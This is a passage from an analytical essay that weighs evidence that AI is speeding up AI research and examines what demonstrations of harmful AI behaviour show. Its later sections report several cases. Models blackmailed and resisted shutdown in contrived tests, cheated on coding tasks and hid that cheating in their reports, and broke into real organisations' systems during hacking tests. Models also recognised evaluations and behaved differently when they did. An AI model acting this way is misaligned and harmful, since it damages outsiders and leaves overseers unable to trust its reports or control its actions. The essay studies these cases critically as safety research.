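Ruling out explanations one at a time works only if the list is complete, and the pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best scores on its index to April 2024, when AI could do much less research than it can now. It roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. A new training method could have contributed to the recent acceleration in the same way. The recent acceleration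 is therefore only modest evidence that AI caused it, and the main evidence of how much AI contributed is what METR saw inside the company.

In METR's assessment, AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own, although researchers described "signs of life". The assessment therefore describes people working faster with AI's help, an early part of automating AI research.

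### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could say when information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, and it disclosed that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers accelerate.

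The chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. The company's head of UK and Ireland replied a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

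METR's main conclusion therefore does not yet meet the narrow standard of evidence. This matters in practice. Lewis and colleagues found the flaws in the reactor study because they could follow its calculations, though with difficulty, and titotal found the flaws in the AI Futures Project's model because its code was public. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check the evidence behind the 80% for similar mistakes.

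METR's conclusion is still evidence in the broad sense, even to readers who cannot assess the basis for it themselves. Its strength depends on how likely METR would have been to report a doubling if there had not been one. METR is funded by donations, and Anthropic had no control over its methods or conclusions. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result probably does not just reflect their expectations.

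There are also reasons for caution. The team was not unanimous, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. METR also points out that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

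As an alternative to publishing everything, a second group could examine the same records in confidence and reach its own conclusion before seeing METR's. Readers would still have to trust somebody, but two independent conclusions that agreed would be better evidence than one.

### A stricter review in May

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed that argument in May and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it.

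Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options, and a misleading framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic had considered only the full automation of research and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before then.

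METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 suggested that the model could not do the research by itself, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any important field. But METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

The same test applies to METR's November assessment. The published evidence supports the claim that Anthropic's models have been improving faster, by an uncertain amount, but does not by itself establish that AI caused most of the increase. METR is open about this gap in a way that Anthropic was not in February, but the evidence is still missing.

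Public and private evidence also differed on a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In an August document, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. According to Benzinga (2026), it was less confident of this than before because its models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests. Brinsa reports that in a private version of the document, the company put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

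Whether the number is above or below two matters because Anthropic's policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

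Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further and interprets the November assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. One difficulty is that METR compared recent progress with a 19-month average, while the policy refers to the fastest earlier pace. Anthropic may have been improving unusually slowly during those 19 months. However, the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause. That standard is sensible for an early warning, which should come before anyone is certain, and the published evidence probably meets it.

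### Why people misjudge their own speed

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them can be very wrong, as a trial with programmers showed in early 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

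The tools in the trial are long out of date, so its results don't show how much AI helps today. They are still good evidence that people can misjudge whether AI is helping them, even just after finishing the work.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but by February 2026 more programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR 2026). The people who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would tend to underestimate AI's effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. Some participants now ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

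Without a reliable trial, researchers have gone back to surveys and other rough indicators. METR (2026) defended its own survey, published in May, as cheap and useful for questions that would otherwise be impossible to study, but warned that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The survey had separate questions about speed and the value of the work. This distinction is helpful because someone who uses AI to finish ten minor tasks in an afternoon has worked fast but may not have produced ten times as much value.

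The available figures for AI companies differ widely. *wunan's Shortform* gives a secondhand figure from late 2025 for employees who used AI heavily. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outsider's estimate for engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* counts lines of code.

| Period | Measure | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Heavy users at Anthropic, judging their own productivity (median) | 2 times |
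| Early 2026 | Outside estimate of how much faster engineers worked | 1.6 times |
| April to June 2026 | Lines of code per engineer per day at Anthropic | 8 times |
| October 2026 | Anthropic staff, judging their own work in informal polls (average) | 12 times |
| October 2026 | Growth in AECI scores compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times |

Anthropic says its own figure for code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Staff answered the October polls with emoji reactions in a chat program, and METR gave the results little weight.

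Exaggeration alone probably does not explain the difference between 12 and 1.9. In the 2025 trial, the programmers overestimated how fast they worked with AI by about half. Correcting for an error of that size would lower a reported gain of 12 times only to about eight. Most of the difference is probably because the poll asked about individual work, while the index reflects the progress of the whole company. An experiment that takes an hour to set up instead of a day may still have to wait a week for chips. Experiments that take little effort also tend to be the ones nobody thought worth doing before, so doing more of them adds less.

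Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how much a claim of fourfold productivity implies when taken literally. Anthropic would be as well off with no AI if its technical employees worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that the models of the time were that useful.

### Working backwards from the doubling

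Cotra instead takes the doubling as given and calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be working to produce it.

AI improves through better software and larger training runs. If each accounted for half of the earlier progress, and training runs kept growing at their old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Better software takes both researchers and chips for experiments. If labour and chips are equally important, making software improve three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for some uncertainty about the first step, Cotra gives a range of four to nine times as much labour. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

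She finds that this matches the staff's twelvefold figure surprisingly well. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because under her method a poll result anywhere between three and 27 could have appeared to confirm the doubling. If progress were only 1.4 times as fast, as METR found with all developers included, the same calculation would give about a threefold increase in labour. If labour had a weight of one-third, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, tripling the pace of software progress would require 27 times as much labour.

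Her calculation shows that the two figures are compatible, and it shows why a company may see large gains in individual productivity long before they have much effect on its overall pace.

### Signs from outside Anthropic

Public records of discoveries avoid some of the problems of company data. METR's *Notes* describe an August 2026 study in which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used such records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models had made discoveries more frequent. Other people can repeat the count and argue about what belongs in it, so the method comes much closer to the narrow standard of evidence. The count for mathematics would need updating because OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium Prize problem the month after the study came out.

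Algorithms is the only one of the three fields that is close to AI research. A burst of discoveries in mathematics is good evidence that AI can do difficult intellectual work whose results a computer or an expert can check. It is weaker evidence that AI is building better AI, because new training methods usually require costly experiments, unlike most proofs. The count of discoveries can also rise because more people are using AI to look for them, even if the AI has not improved.

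METR has studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that is closer to real AI research. Participants compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. METR separated the improvements made by people from those made by AI agents. Anyone can see the code and rerun it, but a trick that works on a small model may not work on a large one, which is one of the things Ho and Whitfill want to test.

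### What companies and governments could track

If companies kept and shared better records, nobody would have to rely so heavily on a single confidential study. CSET points out that public evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from companies' "patchy, voluntary releases", and that recent transparency laws do not focus on such automation.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures, some of which would show how much of the research AI does. These include the number of human researchers, how they spend their time, how a company divides its computing power, and the share of its research budget spent on capital, such as computers, instead of wages. If spending shifted quickly from staff to AI while progress continued, that would be better evidence of automation than a poll, because companies have to actually spend the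 money they report. Tracking this spending would also supply the data that Cunningham and colleagues lacked.

Other measures concern whether people can still supervise the work. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much supervision AI research needs and how much it gets. AI could narrow the gap by checking code and keeping detailed logs of its work, or widen it by producing more than people have time to review. To tell which is happening, a company could record how often it uses AI for important decisions, what its AI systems have permission to do, and how many of their errors human reviewers miss. If the company used AI for more important decisions and reviewers also missed more errors, that would be much more worrying than either change alone.

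They also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up everything else. Safety research may benefit less, because improvements in safety are harder to measure than improvements in coding. An index of capabilities would not show this difference. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two kinds of research, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

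Because some of this information is commercially sensitive, the proposal allows companies to report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence. Governments could then publish totals for the whole industry. This would partly answer Anthropic's worry about helping its competitors, since a total for several companies reveals little about any one of them. But totals would not show that a particular company had crossed a threshold, so somebody would still need to see the individual figures.

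### A faster pace or a self-sustaining one

METR's assessment and related evidence make it likely that AI is now speeding up AI research in at least one leading company. Nobody has yet shown that this acceleration sustains itself, as an intelligence explosion would require. In the basic model, *r* = 1 marks the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

The pace of progress could double whether AI gave research a one-time boost or set off an acceleration that sustained itself. If AI tools made every researcher more productive and then stopped improving, progress would speed up, then slow down again as the easier ideas ran out. If the acceleration sustained itself, the pace would keep rising even without faster growth in the number of people or chips. One year of data with one visible change of pace is not enough to tell these apart. Cotra argues that even staying at the doubled pace would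 require AI's help to keep growing, because ideas would be getting harder to find at twice the old rate. If she is right, another year at the same pace would be some evidence that the feedback was getting stronger, though progress would still fall short of an explosion.

The pace may have continued to rise. After redrawing the chart in several ways, dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice that rate only recently, but warns that the errors are large enough for the pattern to be noise. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis, so economists who expect a chip shortage to hold research back cannot check whether METR has answered them.

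Some of the speed is also expensive. Using OpenAI's published figures, dprkay estimates that the company's heaviest AI users among researchers were each using about $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August 2026, twice as much as five weeks earlier. At that rate, a researcher who worked 250 days a year would use almost $1.9 million worth. The real cost to OpenAI may be only a tenth of this, but even then the company could afford just a few more doublings. If much of the recent acceleration came from a rapid increase in each researcher's AI use, it will fade when the budget stops growing, unless the AI improves enough to make up the difference.

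Cotra's most alarming conclusion, that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, assumes that the gains compound. The index offers a rough test of this. On METR's chart, Anthropic's scores have recently been rising by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before October 2025. If they rise by about 29 points again in the year to October 2027, the pace will have stayed the same, and Cotra's extrapolation will have been wrong. If they rise by 50 or more while spending on chips, staff and AI workers grows no faster than before, we would have much better reason to think that the gains were compounding. Anthropic will need harder tests before then, because a model that already answers nearly every question correctly can't score much higher.

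## What demonstrations of harmful behaviour show

Faster AI research would lead to a catastrophe only if the resulting systems, or people using them, acted harmfully and safeguards failed. Most of the evidence for those steps comes from demonstrations, which are experiments or observed incidents cited to support one step of the argument. People often agree about what happened in a demonstration but disagree about what it implies.

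### Alien drives or human ones

In the online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour by real AI systems, which Barnett and colleagues quote. In tests, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed and wrote self-spreading programs, and several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. The other three cases are Grok's "MechaHitler" episode, an update that made ChatGPT extremely flattering, and chatbots that drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should expect such misbehaviour if AI systems have "alien drives" that mostly but not entirely coincide with being helpful, and should not expect it if making AI nice were easy.

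Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are human failings, since Hitler was a person and people also cheat, flatter and blackmail. They add that most chatbots do none of these things most of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the strange things models do when given inputs designed to make them misbehave. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to think that a superintelligent AI would be operating on inputs chosen that way.

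Most of the listed behaviours fit both theories. A model that learned from human writing might imitate an antisemite, and so might a model with strange drives. Grok's outburst is therefore about equally likely under either theory. The cheating is more informative, because the developers wanted working code and got a model that sometimes only made its code appear to work. This shows that training can produce something the developers didn't intend, but it doesn't show that the result is alien.

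Whether an AI's drives are alien may also matter less than both sides suggest. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out that a person who became superintelligent could be a disaster too, because they would probably have selfish preferences. The rarity of harmful behaviour is only partly reassuring. If one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, ten million conversations a day produce ten such cases. That may be tolerable when the result is an insult, but not when the system controls something important.

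The two theories differ more clearly about what happens when developers try to fix a fault, for example by training a model to stop cheating on one kind of task. If Barnett and colleagues are right, the improvement should carry over to unfamiliar tasks and to more capable models. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory implies instead that the cheating should return in another form, especially where nobody is likely to notice.

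Some evidence favours Barnett and colleagues. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods greatly reduced the faults, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had not trained on, to long conversations that probed for bad behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, given up to eight hours each, did worse than the agents. However, public tests already existed for all ten faults, and developers cannot train against a fault they have not found.

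One can also accept the reassuring view of today's models and still expect trouble. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

### What went wrong with talking apes

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Reports like this convinced many scientists that apes could learn language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In one 16-sign "sentence", Nim repeatedly demanded an orange.

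In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI "scheming" has repeated these mistakes. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people do not want the system to have. Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, and say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

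"Lessons from a Chimp" first objects to anecdotes used as evidence. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. The story usually leaves out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. One striking case, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, means little unless researchers also count the unremarkable ones.

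Many studies also lack a control, a comparison in which the suspected cause is absent. In research on "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, experimenters told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. This result is consistent with models simply following instructions. Other experimenters told a model to finish a set of maths problems and then to shut down, and it sometimes kept working. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If its responses are just as inconsistent about desserts, its failure to shut down is not evidence of a wish to survive.

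Summerfield and colleagues think researchers often exaggerate as well. In a chess study, OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, which they agree was cheating. But the study also counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, when they might simply have been bad moves. In the blackmail study, the experimenters acknowledged that their story had closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and had put it under strong pressure.

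These criticisms limit what a contrived test can establish, but such a test can still be useful. If a company says its training makes blackmail impossible, one case refutes the claim. To estimate how often a model would blackmail people at work, we would need to know how often it encounters similar situations and what it does when it has other options.

Summerfield and colleagues' comparison between AI models and actors is less convincing. They argue that a model's conduct in a fictional scenario does not predict its conduct elsewhere, just as an actor who plays a gangster does not hurt anyone after the show. But an actor knows what is part of the performance, while a model can mistake a real computer network for part of the fiction and do real damage while playing its role, as several models did in 2026.

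### The break-ins of 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. It had searched 141,006 test runs for such cases. A later search found a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic had intended each model to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It told the models they had no internet access, but an error in an outside partner's test environment left them connected. The instructions did not state which systems a model was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

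| Model | What it did | How it described the systems it attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Parts of a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, and stopped after recognising a real company's name | Parts of a replica of the internet |
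| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded and changed user records at a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's information | Machines set up for the exercise |

In July, Anthropic mostly accepted these descriptions and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It changed its mind in a longer assessment in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. Summerfield and colleagues had warned against reading beliefs into a model's words when the result is alarming, and the same practice had led Anthropic to a reassuring conclusion.

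Anthropic tested the models' explanations. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of these reruns, up from about 11%, but it acted against the target about as often as before. It abandoned the plan to publish only when a message stated outright that the system was real.

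The other models responded differently. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so further evidence made no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%. The internal research model always gave up within four turns if, just after its original target had disappeared, Anthropic offered it a permitted way to abandon the task. It may have stopped in the actual incident by luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns from that point.

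Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned with bias, favouring evidence that let them continue. It found no sign that they had coordinated with other AI systems, pursued goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, it found weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, but considered this inconclusive. It regarded the incidents as more severe cases of known faults and thought them unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked for a cyberattack.

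Anthropic did not find a single root cause. It had removed some training meant to teach Mythos 5 to accept failure when a task was impossible, partly because it suspected the training made the model lazy. It now calls the removal a mistake that probably contributed to the behaviour.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes sceptics who suspected marketing or pointed out that the models would not have hacked anyone without being asked. The models were indeed asked to attack, but nobody asked them to attack those victims. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet without the connection error, during a UK AI Security Institute test in which the testers had deliberately given it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

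The incidents are good evidence that a capable system can harm outsiders while pursuing a task, even after seeing signs that it should stop. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems seek power. Mythos 5 briefly looked for money to pay for something its plan required, which is a small example of instrumental convergence. But it did so to finish its assignment and, unlike Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, did not try to hide what it was doing.

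We also do not know how common such behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other incidents as severe. But most of those transcripts probably did not combine a hard or impossible task with an open connection and vague limits. To estimate the risk, we would need to know how many did.

Most of this account comes from Anthropic, whose models caused the damage. The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to let METR investigate independently, so others can check part of its interpretation.

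### When a model recognises the test

Developers mostly look for such faults before release, and this works less well if a model can tell when someone is testing its behaviour. In November 2026, METR reported on a study in which AI agents explored 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the test environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

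The study did not compare tests with real use. But a model that can recognise tests of its conduct could behave well in them and differently elsewhere, so a good result would be weaker evidence. Suppose a well-behaved model passes a test 95% of the time, and a badly behaved one passes 30% of the time when it doesn't recognise the test. The likelihood ratio of a pass in favour of good behaviour is then about 3.2. If the badly behaved model recognises the test 90% of the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes 93% of the time. The ratio falls to 1.02, so a pass is almost no evidence of good behaviour.

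Whether a model recognises a test matters only if it changes what the model does. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, checked this by adding one sentence to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, which told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This is the kind of controlled comparison that Summerfield and colleagues ask for, though it covers one task and peralice calls the work very tentative.

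Companies do not always report how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that this awareness influenced a choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

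Suspecting a test could make a model behave better or worse. A model that thinks someone is judging its conduct has a reason to behave well, but one that thinks nothing around it is real may be more willing to cause harm. Anthropic rebuilt the hacking test as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs, the models had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. Those rates may therefore overstate how often the models would cause such harm in real use, just as good results in an obvious test of honesty may overstate how honest a model is.

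In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher who had studied o3 with OpenAI says that some alignment training at least doubled how often the model showed awareness of being tested. Some of the improvement developers measure after such training could therefore come from the model getting better at spotting tests. Chen and colleagues' results are open to the same doubt.

Researchers can make tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They separately examined whether the models could tell such tests from real work. Developers can also monitor what models do outside tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and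 audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real work avoids artificial settings, but it may reveal a fault only after it has harmed someone.

### Five grades of demonstration

The table arranges demonstrations roughly by how close they come to the harm that people fear.

| Demonstration | What it supports | What it leaves open | What would count against the risk claim |
|---|---|---|---|
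| Contrived test | A system is able to choose a harmful action | How often it would do so with less pressure and more options | Models rarely choose harm even under pressure, or waver just as much in a harmless version of the same conflict |
| Realistic test | A system tends to act harmfully in work it might really do | Whether it recognised the test | Harmful behaviour is rare, and stays rare as the tests become harder to recognise |
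| Unprompted behaviour in use | Systems act harmfully outside tests | How common this is, and whether it reflects a lasting goal | Large random samples of real use contain very few cases, and fewer as models become more capable |
| Repeated behaviour that survives correction | Training does not reliably remove harmful tendencies, so one safeguard is failing | Whether a better method would work, and how much harm the system could do | Fixes carry over to new situations and to more capable models |
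| Serious damage | Several safeguards can fail at once | Whether the system's own goals were to blame, and whether the harm could grow into a catastrophe | Capable systems with wide access work for years without serious damage, or people contain each failure early |

The blackmail study belongs in the first row, and Souly and colleagues' simulated jobs belong in the second. Grok's outburst and ChatGPT's flattery happened in ordinary use, although users had partly provoked Grok. The break-ins fall between the second and third rows, because the victims were real but Anthropic had told the models to attack something.

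Cheating on tasks is the best candidate for the fourth row. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated in early 2025, and Fable 5.2 still did in November 2026, though the rate has fallen. Across peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, in about 30%. Peralice at first thought Anthropic might have solved the problem, but then found that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed some of its solutions in ways that hid what they did. The record so far suggests that correction has some effect, but that developers can't easily train such faults away.

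In the last row, the deaths that Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to chatbots and the loss of records to a hacking model are both serious damage, but neither case involved an AI that could resist people's efforts to stop it. None of the five kinds of demonstration shows by itself that AI could overpower human institutions. That claim needs separate evidence about what AI systems can do. Waiting for the last kind of demonstration would be a poor plan if there is a sharp line beyond which failures are fatal.

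A contrived experiment can be better than an incident at showing why a behaviour happened, so demonstrations nearer the bottom of the table are not always more informative. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of an earlier attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face. The ordinary version of Claude Opus 4.8 never carried out the attack, but a version trained in settings that encouraged cheating did so in 38% of runs. Because Anthropic had changed the training deliberately, this is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can lead it to do worse things. It also gives developers something to fix.

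Behaviour that recurs after correction is probably the most useful kind to watch for, because it can distinguish the two theories before a disaster. Anthropic says its newest models show much less of the biased reasoning behind the break-ins, and that extra training on accepting failure reduced it. If that improvement lasts in more capable models, including in work they cannot distinguish from ordinary use, Barnett and colleagues' view will gain support. Yudkowsky and Soares's view will gain support if each new generation instead produces new justifications for continuing the behaviour.
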